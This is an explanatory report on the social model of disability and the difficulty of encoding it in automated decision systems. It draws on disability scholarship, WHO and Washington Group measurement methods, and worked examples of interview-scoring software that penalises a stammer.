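# Why the social model of disability is hard to encode in automated decision systems

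## What are the social model and automated decision systems?

The social model of disability is the view that barriers in society, rather than impairments themselves, disable people. An impairment is a lasting difference or loss in how a body or mind works, such as a stammer or paralysis. A barrier is any rule, technology, attitude or feature of a setting that restricts a person with an impairment, such as a flight of steps or an employer's prejudice. Disabled activists in Britain developed the view in the 1970s, and legislators and social scientists have since adopted versions of it.

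An automated decision system is software that uses recorded data to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person. Public bodies use such systems to work out who is eligible for benefits, lenders to grade loan applications, and employers to sift job applicants. The data are mostly facts about the individual. The social model is hard to encode in these systems partly because it places the cause of disability outside the individual, in settings that the data rarely describe.

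### The medical model and the social model

On the medical model, disability is an attribute of the person, caused by a health condition and identified by a diagnosis. If steps at the door keep a wheelchair user out of a building, the explanation is the user's paralysed legs. The obvious responses are treatment and rehabilitation or, where those fail, financial compensation. Few people defend this position outright. David Wasserman and Sean Aas (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry, describe it as a view that health professionals, bioethicists and philosophers slip into when they overlook what the environment contributes.

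The challenge to it came from the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), which Paul Hunt and other disabled people formed in Britain in the early 1970s. According to Barnes, in *Implementing the Social Model*, many members lived in residential institutions, and they worked mainly through confidential letters and circulars. In November 1975 UPIAS met the Disability Alliance, a federation of organisations campaigning for a national disability income. UPIAS and the Disability Alliance's *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976) summarises the meeting and includes a commentary from each side.

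In it the Union declared that "it is society which disables physically impaired people", and distinguished impairment from disability, two words that people ordinarily use interchangeably. Impairment meant lacking all or part of a limb, or having a defect in a limb, organ or mechanism of the body. Disability meant "the disadvantage or restriction of activity caused by a contemporary social organisation" that takes little or no account of people with such impairments and so excludes them from mainstream life.

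In the example of the steps, the paralysis is the impairment, and the disability is the exclusion from the building, which the steps cause. If the owner puts in a ramp, the disability at that door ends, while the person's legs, diagnosis and medical notes stay the same. *The CRPD and ICF Definitions of Disability*, from the UN commission for Western Asia (ESCWA), still teaches this distinction, explaining that paralysed legs may stop a person from standing, walking or climbing stairs, but environmental barriers are what make the person disabled.

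The Union observed that people who wear glasses for mild visual impairments are no poorer than their neighbours, whereas society shuts out people who are blind or deaf, who cannot speak or who use wheelchairs. It concluded that differences in exclusion come from how society treats each impairment. That may not explain the whole difference, because mild short-sightedness is also a smaller loss than paralysis, and glasses largely correct it. Still, the comparison shows that a person can have an impairment and hardly any disability.

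The Union and the Alliance both wanted more financial help for disabled people, but they disagreed about what campaigning for it would lead to. The Union regarded poverty as a symptom of exclusion, and it complained that the Alliance was looking for the remedy in the wrong place by "concentrating on the assessment of the individual" and on the small details of how each person performs social activities. The scored questionnaires that benefits agencies use today are assessments of this kind.

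Mike Oliver, a disabled academic who taught social workers, gave the social model its name. He used the heading "A Social Model of Disability" for a section of his paper in Campling's *The Handicapped Person*, the proceedings of a conference for social workers held in Bath in September 1981. The name is usually dated to 1983, when he published the book *Social Work with Disabled People*, and the University of Kent's *Disability Rights Activist and Author* page also gives that date. His main example in the 1981 paper was housing. On what he called the individual model, the problem is a disabled person's difficulty in getting in and out, bathing or reaching the kitchen, whereas on the social model it is a house that does not suit the person living in it.

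The Union's definitions covered only physical impairments. In the 1981 paper, Oliver followed the Union's Vic Finkelstein in including sensory impairments too. For example, a deaf person who manages well face to face is at a disadvantage when business moves to the telephone or a meeting takes place in a room too dark for lip-reading. Oliver also extended the argument to intellectual impairments, where the barrier is what a society expects every adult to be able to do.

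In *The Individual and Social Models of Disability*, a paper for a workshop with the Royal College of Physicians, Oliver (1990) insisted that there was no "medical model" of disability. There was an individual model, which treats disability as a personal tragedy, and medicalization was one part of it. The term "medical model" remained in use. Oliver regarded disability as a social state and objected to doctors controlling it, but not to their treating illness.

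Michael Oliver did not see the social model as a rejection of all help aimed at individuals, though people sometimes read it that way. *Michael Oliver Tribute 2019* (Lisicki, 2019) reprints a passage in which he says that medical, rehabilitative, educational and employment support for individuals can all be useful. In the same passage he makes a more demanding claim, that nobody should treat one barrier in isolation. He attributes unemployment among disabled people to transport, education and culture as well as to how employers organise work.

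### Two readings of the social model

On the strong reading, society alone causes disability, and impairment plays no part. Wasserman and Aas, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, write that the Union's wording "appears to deny any causal role to impairment". They also report a defence that the Union was only reserving the word "disability" for social exclusion, and never claimed that impairments are unimportant. Critics of the strong reading reply that some impairments would be a disadvantage in almost any society.

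Under an interactional definition, disability arises only from an impairment and a setting together. The World Health Organization adopted such a definition in its 2001 classification of functioning and disability. The best-known legal version is in the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006.

Strictly speaking, the convention does not define disability. ESCWA instead points readers to two passages. The preamble describes disability as "an evolving concept" that results from the interaction between people with impairments and "attitudinal and environmental barriers". Article 1 describes people with disabilities, who "include" anyone with a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with "various barriers", "may hinder" them from taking part in society as fully and effectively as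 everyone else.

Several words in Article 1 matter to anyone turning it into a data field. "Include" leaves the group open, so a note on the convention in the United Nations legal library treats the listed impairments as a minimum. "May hinder" covers people who have not yet met a barrier. "Various barriers" comes with no list, so an official cannot tell from the text alone which features of a workplace or website to look for.

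Both readings support building a ramp at the steps, but they differ on how much a description of someone's body says about their disability. On the strong reading, even a detailed description of the body doesn't describe the disability at all. On the interactional definition, it is half of what is needed, and the other half is a description of the setting. A file that contains only the word "paraplegia" would be the same whether the wheelchair user was at the foot of the steps or the foot of the ramp.

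From here on, this report uses "disability" in the interactional sense, because that sense is closest to the law and a system designer could try to meet it. The report uses the strong reading, and calls it by that name, when discussing whether the social model itself rules out measuring individuals.

Preferences about wording differ too. The Union and Oliver wrote "disabled people", by which they meant people whom society disables. The convention uses "persons with disabilities". Binns and Kirkham (2021) follow the convention in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, but acknowledge that opinions vary.

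### From recorded facts to a decision

A lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, the facts that the software takes as input, such as income, existing debts and perhaps how the applicant filled in the form. Each also contains a label, the recorded outcome, which here is "repaid" or "defaulted". A computer then searches for the rule that best predicts the labels from the features across the past cases. A rule of this kind, which assigns people to categories, is called a classifier.

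In one of the simplest kinds, each feature gets a weight and the system adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + (weight n × feature n)

A new applicant has features but no label yet, since nobody knows whether this person will repay. The system computes the score and compares it with a threshold. The lender grants the loan if the score is at or above the threshold and refuses it otherwise. The lender chooses the threshold by weighing bad debts against lost business. If the threshold is 70, applicants who score 69 and 70 will get opposite decisions even though they may be alike in every way that matters.

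In some systems, officials set the weights by hand instead of using a model that learns them from past cases. For example, an agency might assign points to each answer on a benefits form and pay anyone who scores above a certain total. These systems follow the same steps: they combine features into a score, then compare the score with a threshold to reach a decision.

Automated decision systems involve people to different degrees. Binns and Kirkham explain that EU and UK data protection law places extra restrictions on decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. In other cases, a member of staff sees the score and makes the final choice. The difference can be small, since a manager who interviews only the people above the threshold lets the software reject everyone else.

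### Three jobs for disability in one system

Some automated decision systems decide whether a person counts as disabled. A tool for assessing disability benefit claims, for example, uses facts about a claimant to judge whether they are disabled enough to qualify. The agency has to choose and record a definition of disability before the tool can run, and a mistake can leave someone without support.

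Disability can also define a group that the law protects from discrimination. It is one of nine protected characteristics in the UK's Equality Act 2010, along with race, sex and age. Here the system decides something else, such as who gets a job, and the concern is whether disabled people get worse results. Checking this by comparing scores requires knowing which applicants are disabled. The protected group may also differ from the group that qualifies for a benefit, since someone whose impairment does not entitle them to money may still have a right to equal treatment at work.

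An impairment can affect a person's score even when the system has no record of disability, because it can influence other features that the system uses. Binns and Kirkham give an example from lending, where some firms report that applicants who capitalise words correctly tend to be better credit risks. A person with dyslexia may make more capitalisation errors and lose points for them, while being just as likely to repay. Removing every health question from the application form would not prevent this, because the lender would still score capitalisation. Binns and Kirkham present this as a risk and give no count of dyslexic borrowers whom lenders have refused. They raise a similar concern about security systems that identify people by their typing rhythm, which may fail for someone born with fewer fingers.

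These jobs have conflicting data requirements. A benefits agency has to record something about disability to decide a disability claim, but a lender can harm dyslexic applicants without knowing they are dyslexic.

### An applicant with a stammer

Binns and Kirkham apply the law to an imaginary employer that buys an AI service to analyse and score video interviews. The applicants have speech impairments. A stammer is one such impairment.

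Suppose an applicant with a stammer records answers to interview questions. The software turns the recording into features, which might include the length of pauses, the speed of speech and the number of repeated sounds. The labels come from earlier candidates, some of whom the employer hired and rated as successful. If most of the successful candidates spoke fluently, the fitted rule will probably give long pauses a negative weight. Say the threshold is 60 out of 100. The same answers in fluent speech would have scored 68, but the pauses take off 12, so the applicant scores 56 and is rejected. Binns and Kirkham consider it plausible that a system would mistake the effects of a speech impairment for patterns of speech that went with weaker candidates in the past.

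Under the social model, the stammer is the impairment, and the barrier is a format that makes people speak to a camera, together with a scoring rule that penalises pauses. The software is therefore part of the setting, and it helps to create this applicant's disadvantage rather than only recording one that already existed. If the employer had asked for written answers, the stammer would not have affected the score.

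At first, disability affects the applicant's score without being recorded. The employer has only the number, and a 56 looks the same whether the pauses came from a stammer or from not knowing the answer. The score becomes an issue about a protected group once the applicant complains or the employer compares the scores of people with and without speech impairments.

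## Can the social model measure individual people?

Before the employer in the last example can compare the scores of applicants with and without speech impairments, someone has to decide who belongs in each group. The social model offers no test for this. Oliver, who named it, meant it as a tool for changing society, and critics have long argued about whether it can also describe a person. Statisticians have tried to measure disability as an interaction between people and their surroundings. Governments can learn a good deal about countries and districts from these tools, but much less about what any one person should get.

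### A tool for finding barriers

In *The social model of disability: Thirty years on*, Oliver (2013) complained that, thirty years after the book that introduced the model, all people seemed to do was talk about it. He wrote that this had not mattered much in a booming economy but was proving disastrous now that many disabled people were losing benefits and services. According to *Exploring how the social model of disability can be re-invigorated* (Levitt, 2017), Oliver's article recommended that people either replace the model or re-invigorate it.

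Oliver defended the model by calling it "a practical tool, not a theory, an idea or a concept", in a passage that the Centre for Disability Studies at the University of Leeds reprints in its *Michael Oliver Tribute 2019*. He adds that if carpenters had spent their time discussing whether the hammer was adequate for building houses, people would still be living in caves.

A tool of this kind sorts features of settings. An auditor using it on the video interview would go through the employer's process step by step and list the camera format and the penalty for pauses as barriers. The auditor would need to know that some people stammer, but not which applicants do, so the list would be the same whoever applied. On Oliver's view, then, the model does not identify which individuals are disabled, and this is not a defect.

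Some decisions do need a list of people, though. A benefits agency has to decide who gets money, and Oliver disliked what this did to claimants. The disability scholar Jenny Morris (2013) quotes a blog post in which he criticised campaigns against the British government's welfare reforms. Those campaigns had concentrated on the injustice of declaring ill people fit for work, and Oliver thought most of this campaigning had "forced disabled people back into the role of tragic victims of our impairments".

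He may have been right about the effect, but the campaigners had little choice. A claimant whom an assessor has found fit for work has to answer in the assessor's terms, by describing an illness or impairment in detail. Oliver's defence explains why the model does not answer the agency's question, but offers the agency no other way to answer it.

### Are all people with impairments disabled?

Tom Shakespeare, a disabled sociologist, became the model's best-known critic. In *The social model of disability: An outdated ideology?* (2001), Shakespeare and Watson criticised its neglect of impairment, its sharp division between impairment and disability, and its treatment of identity. Shakespeare develops these criticisms in *Social models of disability and other life strategies* (2004). He grants that the model was a brilliant tool for mobilising people, but uses the saying that someone with a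 hammer sees only nails to suggest that it can be applied too widely.

Shakespeare argues that many disabled people experience physical and mental difficulties as well as social barriers, and that the strong social model largely leaves out those difficulties. Feminist writers, including Morris, had already objected in the 1990s that the model excluded much of their personal experience.

Shakespeare also asks whether everyone with an impairment is disabled. One person's impairment may be hidden, and another person may be rich enough not to need public transport, public housing or benefits. "If they are not oppressed, are they then still disabled?" he writes. If the answer is yes, an impairment is enough to make someone disabled, which is the medical model's test. If the answer is no, a person's status depends partly on their wealth and local transport, and the agency would have to update it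 whenever those changed.

Drawing up a list of barriers also requires thinking about bodies. Shakespeare notes that dropped kerbs help wheelchair users but may be dangerous for blind people, that typefaces which suit partially sighted readers may not suit readers with dyslexia, and that some people manage steps better than ramps. He concludes that different people have different requirements, "bringing us back to the individual's impairments". The auditor therefore has to record whom each barrier affects.

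Shakespeare's last objection is that defining disability as social oppression, as another disability scholar, Carol Thomas, had proposed, settles in advance what research is supposed to discover. If "disabled" means "oppressed", a survey cannot find out what share of disabled people are oppressed, because the answer is always all of them. By 2006 he had gone further and concluded that the model "has largely failed to produce good empirical research", as quoted on the website Rethinking Disability.

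Defenders of the social model reply that it doesn't rule out a separate theory of impairment, and that it is a rule of thumb for finding barriers, not a formal definition. This fairly answers the charge that the model neglects pain or fatigue, but it also implies that an agency cannot use the model to determine who is disabled.

### Disability as subordination

A more recent proposal, from Livesley's (2025) doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Disability as Subordination*, locates disability in how other people see someone. The thesis covers only physical disability. Livesley first argues that the social model commits its supporters to less than critics suppose. Oliver's remark that disability is "nothing to do with the body" sounds like the strong reading, but Livesley takes it as advice about which cause deserves attention, because by the model's own definition nobody can be disabled without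 an impairment.

Livesley also separates two claims that critics tend to confuse. The first is that society causes every disadvantage a disabled person faces, which is hard to believe of someone with chronic pain. The second is that the word "disability" covers only the disadvantages that society causes. Supporters of the model need only the second claim, so they can accept that pain is bad in itself. But this definition makes measurement harder. An assessor would have to work out how much of a person's difficulty in keeping a job comes from pain and how much comes from, say, rigid working hours, and count only the latter as disability.

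Livesley still rejects the social model, mainly because of its concept of impairment. The Union's definition and the World Health Organization's (WHO) 1980 definition both amount to a loss or defect in some part of the body or how it works. Under both models, sorting people therefore starts with a medical judgement. Livesley takes up the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's complaint that the social model never explains what makes a bodily difference a defect. Vitiligo, which causes pale patches of skin, could count as a bodily abnormality, yet people do not usually call it a disability.

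On Livesley's account, a person is disabled if two conditions hold. First, others subordinate the person because they believe he or she has bodily features that they take as evidence of a defective body. Second, the society has an ideology according to which those features motivate and justify the subordination. The definition therefore depends on what people believe about the person's body, and that belief may be false.

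An agency using this account to classify people would need data about everyone around them, because a medical file could not settle who is disabled. A man might count as disabled if his colleagues shut him out because they wrongly think he has a degenerative disease, while a woman who keeps a heart condition secret might not. Livesley discusses objections that the account includes too many people or too few, and judges it by whether it helps to overturn the oppression of disabled people. That is a sensible aim for a political concept, but the account would make a poor rule for awarding benefits, since the woman with the heart condition may still need the money.

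### One person in two settings

The WHO's 2001 classification, the International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF), instead lets an assessor record the person and the setting separately. Its main distinction is between capacity and performance. *Generating comprehensive functioning and disability data worldwide* (Sabariego, Fellinghauer and colleagues, 2022) defines capacity as a person's physical and mental capabilities given any health conditions. Performance is what results when that capacity meets the features of the environment, including buildings, attitudes and policies.

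The ICF uses codes to express this. Activity codes start with "d" and environment codes with "e", and the digits before the point identify the topic. The grades after the point range from 0 (no problem) to 4 (complete problem). For an activity, the first grade is for performance and the second is for the person's capacity without help or equipment, as judged by the assessor. For the environment, a point before the grade marks a barrier, and a plus sign marks a facilitator, which makes an activity easier.

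Take the wheelchair user from the earlier example, and suppose the building is a library. An assessor might code the visit like this, before and after the owner replaces the steps with a ramp:

| | Steps | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to move around public buildings | 4 (complete problem) | 4 (complete problem) |
| Performance in this building | 4 (complete problem) | 0 (no problem) |
| Entrance | Barrier, grade 4 | Facilitator, grade 4 |
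| Codes | d4601.44, e1500.4 | d4601.04, e1500+4 |

This is a real achievement. Unlike a file containing only the word "paraplegia", these records differ in just the way the interactional definition requires.

The codes become a problem when an agency has to base decisions on them. If it pays people according to capacity, the wheelchair user qualifies in both columns, but the entrance no longer affects the decision. If it pays according to performance, the entrance counts, but any support that works will disqualify the person who relies on it. Someone who manages well because an assistant comes every morning would score as having no problem and could lose the assistant. The ICF contains no rule for choosing between the two, and the WHO presents it as a way to describe people's situations, not to classify people.

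The codes are also specific to a place. A record from the library does not describe the next building, so an agency that keeps one record per person must pick a setting or average over several. Someone also has to inspect each setting and judge whether to code a barrier as 3 or 4. These difficulties might lead officials to drop that half of the record. Shakespeare mentions a similar complaint about the Nordic countries, where a relational model of disability was influential but, critics say, policy and research did not use it.

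### Six questions and a cut-off

Most countries need something much cheaper than an inspection. In 2001 the United Nations Statistical Commission set up the Washington Group on Disability Statistics, which brings together national statistical offices. Its first task, according to *Harmonizing Disability Data To Improve Disability Research And Policy*, was to write questions short enough for a census.

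The result was the Short Set, six questions about difficulty in everyday functions. As the Washington Group words them, interviewers ask whether a person has difficulty:

- seeing, even if wearing glasses
- hearing, even if using a hearing aid
- walking or climbing steps
- remembering or concentrating
- with self-care, such as washing all over or dressing
- communicating in their usual language, for example understanding or being understood

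There are four possible answers: no difficulty (1), some difficulty (2), a lot of difficulty (3) and cannot do it at all (4). In *How are people with disability identified by the WG-SS questions?*, the Group recommends counting people as disabled if they give at least one answer of 3 or 4. In symbols:

disabled, if the highest of the six answers ≥ 3

Six answers of "some difficulty" therefore leave a person on the non-disabled side, while a single "a lot" puts them on the other.

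The Group deliberately left people's surroundings out of its questions. Mactaggart, Hasan Bek and colleagues (2021), in *Interrogating and Reflecting on Disability Prevalence Data*, explain that testing people for impairments would need clinicians and equipment, and that restrictions on taking part in society vary too much between places for one question to suit everyone. Difficulty with basic activities seemed universal enough to compare. The only parts of the environment that the questions mention are glasses, hearing aids and steps.

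Shakespeare is one of the paper's authors. He and his colleagues reanalysed seven surveys of adults, carried out between 2013 and 2019, and compared the recommended cut-off with a wider one that also counts people who report only "some difficulty":

| Survey | "A lot" or worse | "Some" or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cameroon (one health district) | 6.1% | 66.3% |
| Guatemala (national) | 7.3% | 50.4% |
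| India (one district) | 9.8% | 56.0% |
| Maldives (national) | 6.4% | 46.5% |
| Nepal (one district) | 4.1% | 26.5% |
| Turkey (Syrian refugees in part of Istanbul) | 14.1% | 48.5% |
| Vanuatu (two provinces) | 3.2% | 29.0% |

In the Cameroonian district, one adult in sixteen counts as disabled under the recommended cut-off and two in three under the wider one, based on the same answers from the same people. The choice of cut-off also changes which of the seven populations ranks highest for disability. Under the wider one, Cameroon moves from fifth to first, while the refugees in Turkey drop from first to fourth.

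Measured prevalence also depends on which questions are asked. When the researchers added anxiety and depression to the six functions, prevalence among the refugees in Turkey rose from 14.1% to 21.3% on the recommended cut-offs. Hall, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Undercounts of people with serious mental illness*, likewise warn that the Short Set misses many Americans with mental illnesses. Mactaggart and colleagues report that one study in Britain found a prevalence of 9% with the Short Set and 28% with questions based on the Equality Act's definition of disability.

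The questions are still useful. *What cut-off(s) to use with the Washington Group Short Set of Questions?* (2023) argues that different cut-offs suit different purposes. A city making its public spaces accessible should count everyone with any difficulty, since they might all benefit. A ministry planning long-term care may want to count only people with the most severe difficulties.

The same commentary warns against treating people with "some difficulty" as if they had none. In a South African pilot study, households that included someone with some difficulty earned R3,477 a month on average, less than the R3,638 earned by households that included someone with a lot. The gap is small and comes from one study. Elsewhere, disadvantage usually rises with difficulty, and the commentary gives poverty rates of 44% among women with no difficulty, 49% among those with some and 57% among those with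 at least a lot. Still, the South African figures show that the level of difficulty a person reports can be a poor guide to how disadvantaged they are.

Although the questions hardly mention the setting, statisticians can sometimes infer something about it from the answers. The Washington Group gives the example of a country where milder difficulties keep people in rural areas from taking part, but not people in cities. That would suggest that barriers are worse in the countryside. The inference requires answers from many people in both places because it depends on comparing the two groups.

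One person's answers give no such evidence. The wheelchair user will answer "cannot do it at all" to the question about walking, regardless of whether the library has steps or a ramp. The applicant with a stammer might report "some difficulty" communicating and be classed as non-disabled under the recommended cut-off, even though the interview software has just rejected them because of their pauses.

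### A scale from 0 to 100

The WHO and the World Bank designed their Model Disability Survey to put the environment back into the measurement of disability. Interviewers ask a representative sample of adults about their health and capacity, how much of a problem they have with everyday activities, and their surroundings. Sabariego and colleagues describe how statisticians turn the answers into a scale.

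They start with a Rasch model, a statistical method that places people and questions on the same line. Each person has a position θ, which is higher the more problems they have. Each step up from one answer to the next, for example from "mild" to "moderate", has a position δ. The model links them through the odds of giving the higher answer instead of the one just below it:

ln(probability of the higher answer ÷ probability of the lower answer) = θ − δ

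If θ equals δ, the two answers are equally likely. If θ is one unit higher than δ, the higher answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one. A computer finds the positions that best fit everyone's answers, and the statisticians rescale them so that 0 means the least disability and 100 the most. They do this separately for capacity and performance.

Next they train a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts each person's performance score from their capacity score and their answers about the environment, such as whether they have assistive devices, personal assistance and social support. These predictions become the final scores, which are meant to reflect the combined effect of body and surroundings.

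Finally, the statisticians divide the scale using the sample's mean and its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

| Level of disability | Score |
|---|---|
| None | More than one standard deviation below the mean, or 0 |
| Mild | From there up to the mean |
| Moderate | From the mean up to one standard deviation above it |
| Severe | One standard deviation or more above the mean |

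These cut-offs are relative. If scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of people would count as severely disabled in every country, however good its pavements were. Real scores don't follow the curve exactly, so the share varies somewhat with the shape of the distribution, but not with its overall level. If better buses and housing lowered everyone's score by ten points and statisticians recalculated the cut-offs, the share with severe disability would not change. Sabariego and colleagues acknowledge that no cut-off is perfect and allow countries to choose others.

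The survey is more useful for identifying which barriers matter most. *Identifying key environmental barriers* applies the method to 559 people in the Bankim Health District in Cameroon. The physical environment had by far the most influence on disability, especially transport, the toilet at home and the home itself. For people with moderate or severe disability, the toilet and the home mattered most, followed by other people's attitudes and problems with getting health care. The ranking shows which factors best predicted people's scores, so it doesn't prove that new toilets would lower them. Still, it gives a local government a reason to look at toilets before, for example, public information campaigns. This comes close to what Oliver wanted, because it is evidence about barriers that a government could act on.

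### From a population to one person

Imprecision is only a small part of why these scales fail for individuals. Sabariego and colleagues measure reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.7 is acceptable for describing populations and anything above 0.85 is good enough for individuals. The performance scale exceeded 0.85 in nine of ten countries and reached 0.83 in the tenth, Tajikistan. The capacity scale exceeded 0.85 in six.

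Even a reliable score contains some error. With a reliability of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error is 15 × √(1 − 0.88), or about 5 points, which is enough to put many people near a cut-off on the wrong side of it. These mistakes can cancel out in a prevalence figure. If a survey wrongly counts 50 people as disabled and misses 50 others, its percentage is still right, but an agency that used the same scores to award a benefit would make 100 wrong decisions.

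The random forest creates another problem because the final score is a prediction. Two people with the same capacity score and the same answers about their surroundings get the same result, even if one reports far more trouble in daily life. That is reasonable for a district, where the averages matter, but a claimant's score would describe people like them and would not reflect their own account of their life.

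There is also a limit that no better questionnaire would remove. On the interactional definition, what the steps do to a wheelchair user is a difference between two situations:

effect of the steps = difficulty with steps − difficulty with a ramp

A survey records how each person functions in one situation, but not how the same person would function in another. Statisticians can estimate the average effect of surroundings across a population by comparing people with similar capacities who live in different surroundings, provided the groups are alike in other ways. That average may be quite wrong for a particular person, such as someone who finds steps easier than ramps. Functional assessments used to set care budgets have the same problem when they score a person only once, in one set of circumstances.

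Sometimes an employer can observe how an applicant would score in a different format. The employer could let the applicant with a stammer answer the same kind of questions in writing. If the score rose from 56 to 68, the difference would be fairly good evidence of how much the video format had lowered the applicant's score, though a single retest would also reflect practice and luck. The employer would have to change the interview to get this evidence, because extra questions about the applicant's speech could not provide it.

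## Why is disability not just another input?

A diagnosis is roughly a fixed fact about a job applicant, but disability, on the interactional definition, can change with the setting. An employer whose interview software marks down pauses therefore can't fix the problem just by adding a "disability" column to the data, alongside features such as income, age and typing habits. The column would treat disability as something that stays the same wherever the applicant goes.

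### Disability as a function

Let x stand for the facts about a person, including any impairment. Under the medical model, disability depends on those facts alone:

disability = D(x)

x determines D, so one entry per person is enough. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) compares the software that designers would build under different models of disability. It notes that the medical model often equates disability with a diagnosis, which makes disability "directly representable in data".

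The interactional definition needs two more terms. Let e stand for the environment, including buildings, equipment, rules and other people's attitudes, and let t stand for the task:

disability = D(x, e, t)

To keep things simple, D is 1 if the person is at a disadvantage and 0 if not.

Rehabilitation researchers described disability this way long before classifiers became a concern. *Disability and the Environment*, a chapter in the Institute of Medicine's *Enabling America* (1997), calls disability "a function of the interaction of the person" with social and physical environments. In its examples, x stays fixed and e changes. Someone who can walk only a little is less disabled in flat Chicago than in hilly Pittsburgh, and more disabled in either city in winter than in summer. *Enabling America* also describes disability as a gap between what a person can do and what the environment demands.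 Demands differ between tasks, so the formula includes t separately. A deaf employee may be at no disadvantage answering emails but at a severe disadvantage answering the telephone at the same desk.

Several of the philosophical definitions of disability in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are relative to a context C, so they cannot be used to decide whether a person is disabled until someone specifies C. On Jenkins and Webster's definition, for example, people are disabled relative to a context if their bodies cannot work in the way that the context's social norms assume.

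A system that uses D(x) when the truth is D(x, e, t) can make mistakes in both directions. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe one person with diagnosed chronic pain who meets the medical criteria but, with the right medication and support, is hardly disabled in daily life. They describe another person whose severe arthritis is very disabling in settings that require a lot of movement, but who lacks a diagnosis that meets the official definition.

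More medical detail would not fix this. The wheelchair user in the earlier example has D = 1 at the steps and D = 0 at the ramp, but x is the same in both places. Any rule that uses only x must give the same answer at both, so it will be wrong at one of them.

### What leaving out the setting costs

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a software company wants to warn employers when an interview is putting an applicant with a stammer at a disadvantage. It collects 1,000 past interviews of people who stammer, half conducted by timed video and half in writing. Someone has since assessed each interview and established that the format put the applicant at a disadvantage in 80% of the video interviews and 5% of the written ones.

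| | Timed video | Written | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a disadvantage | 400 | 25 | 425 |
| Not at a disadvantage | 100 | 475 | 575 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

If the records do not include the interview format, the company knows only that 425 of 1,000 people who stammer were at a disadvantage. The best single guess is "not at a disadvantage" for everyone, which is wrong 42.5% of the time. At a firm that uses only video interviews, the same guess is wrong 80% of the time and misses every applicant the warning was supposed to help. At a firm that uses only written interviews, it is wrong just 5% of the time, so a company that tested its product there would conclude that it works very well.

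If the records include the interview format, the company can predict a disadvantage in video interviews and none in written ones. Those predictions are wrong for 100 of the video interviews and 25 of the written ones, an error rate of 12.5%.

The version without the format would still be wrong if it reported a probability instead of a yes or no. It would give every applicant a 42.5% chance of being at a disadvantage, which is about half the true figure for video and more than eight times the true figure for writing. A million more records of the same kind would not help, because they would have no column for the format.

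The best guess depends on where the company got its records. If video interviews made up more than 60% of them, over half of the applicants would have been at a disadvantage, and the best guess would switch to "at a disadvantage" for everyone, even though nothing about people who stammer had changed.

The remaining 12.5% reflects differences between people and between interviews within each format. It also reflects variation in x, which is less fixed than the notation suggests. *Unraveling the mystery of stuttering*, a clinical review, defines situational variability as a noticeable change in how often or how severely a person stutters across speaking situations, contexts, tasks and days. An assessor who listens to one conversation may therefore record no stammer, so even the column meant to describe only the person depends on the setting of the assessment.

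If an employer has only ever used one interview format, e never changes, so D(x, e, t) behaves like a function of the person and the task. A firm that used only video could predict disadvantage with an error of 20% without recording the format. But its records would contain no evidence about what would happen if it stopped using video, which is what an applicant with a stammer most needs it to know.

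### Adjustments that nobody has tried

Many countries legally require employers to make reasonable adjustments, which are changes, such as extra time or a different format, that remove a disabled person's disadvantage. To choose one for an applicant, the employer has to compare D in the current setting with D in the adjusted one, as with the steps and the ramp. If nobody has tried the adjustment with that applicant, the second value is missing.

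Statisticians often fill in missing values from similar cases, and that works here if similar people have already had the adjustment. If the company's records cover only timed video and written interviews, they contain nothing on an untimed conversation with a human interviewer. A classifier will still produce a number if someone enters that setting, but it will be an extrapolation.

The cases that do exist may also be unrepresentative, because people usually get an adjustment only if they ask for it and someone agrees. In the invented example, the applicants who took the written interview may have asked for it because they write well. The rate of disadvantage in that format among all people who stammer would then be higher than 5%, and the company would overestimate how much switching to writing helps.

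A change that helps most people may not help a particular person. The Institute of Medicine cites a 1995 study of wheelchair users who had ramps installed at home. Two-thirds of them went out more often afterwards, a large effect for a simple change, but a third did not. Before the ramps were installed, all of them would have had the same entry in a data column for steps at the front door.

Adjustments also suit some people and not others. In a score that adds up weighted features, "extra time" gets one weight, so it changes everyone's prediction by the same number of points. Binns and Kirkham point out that more time may be a reasonable solution for some applicants but will not necessarily help someone whose disability prevents the facial movements that interview software associates with successful candidates. The system therefore has to account for combinations of impairment, setting and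 task. With 50 impairments, 20 settings and 10 tasks, there are already 10,000 combinations. Modern classifiers can find combinations without anyone listing them first, but only if past cases contain them, and many of the 10,000 will have no cases.

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about how to measure justice. John Rawls proposed measuring it by the resources people have, such as income, rights and opportunities. Amartya Sen objected in 1979 that this ignores differences between people and their circumstances, and that what matters is what people are able to do and be. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) argues that many measures in machine learning resemble Rawls's and have the same weakness. A column recording whether an applicant was offered extra time is a measure of this kind, since it shows what the employer provided but not whether the applicant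 could benefit from it.

Prediction may also conflict with the law. According to Binns and Kirkham, an adjustment can be legally reasonable in the UK even if it is unlikely to work, so long as there is "just a prospect" of success. Suppose an adjustment has a 20% chance of helping. Software that reports only the most likely outcome will predict failure and be right 80% of the time, but an employer that followed it would never make an adjustment that the law may require. Reporting the 20% chance would be better, but calculating it requires past cases. Without them, the employer can learn whether the adjustment helps only by trying it.

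### Old settings in new decisions

An entry for D(x, e, t) is true only of a particular time, and events far from the person can make it false. According to the Institute of Medicine, deaf Americans in the 1990s had to buy an expensive unit to see captions on television, until federal legislation led manufacturers to build a captioning chip into all new sets. Similarly, a deaf person with a text telephone could call only people who also owned one. Where a relay service provided an operator to pass messages between text and speech, the same person could use the same device to call anyone. A file recording this person's hearing and equipment would not have shown the change.

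Impairments change too. Some conditions are progressive, and a stammer can vary from day to day. An organisation can date its records and update them, but it has to decide how often. Updating a person's details also will not capture changes in their surroundings, such as a local employer's new telephone system.

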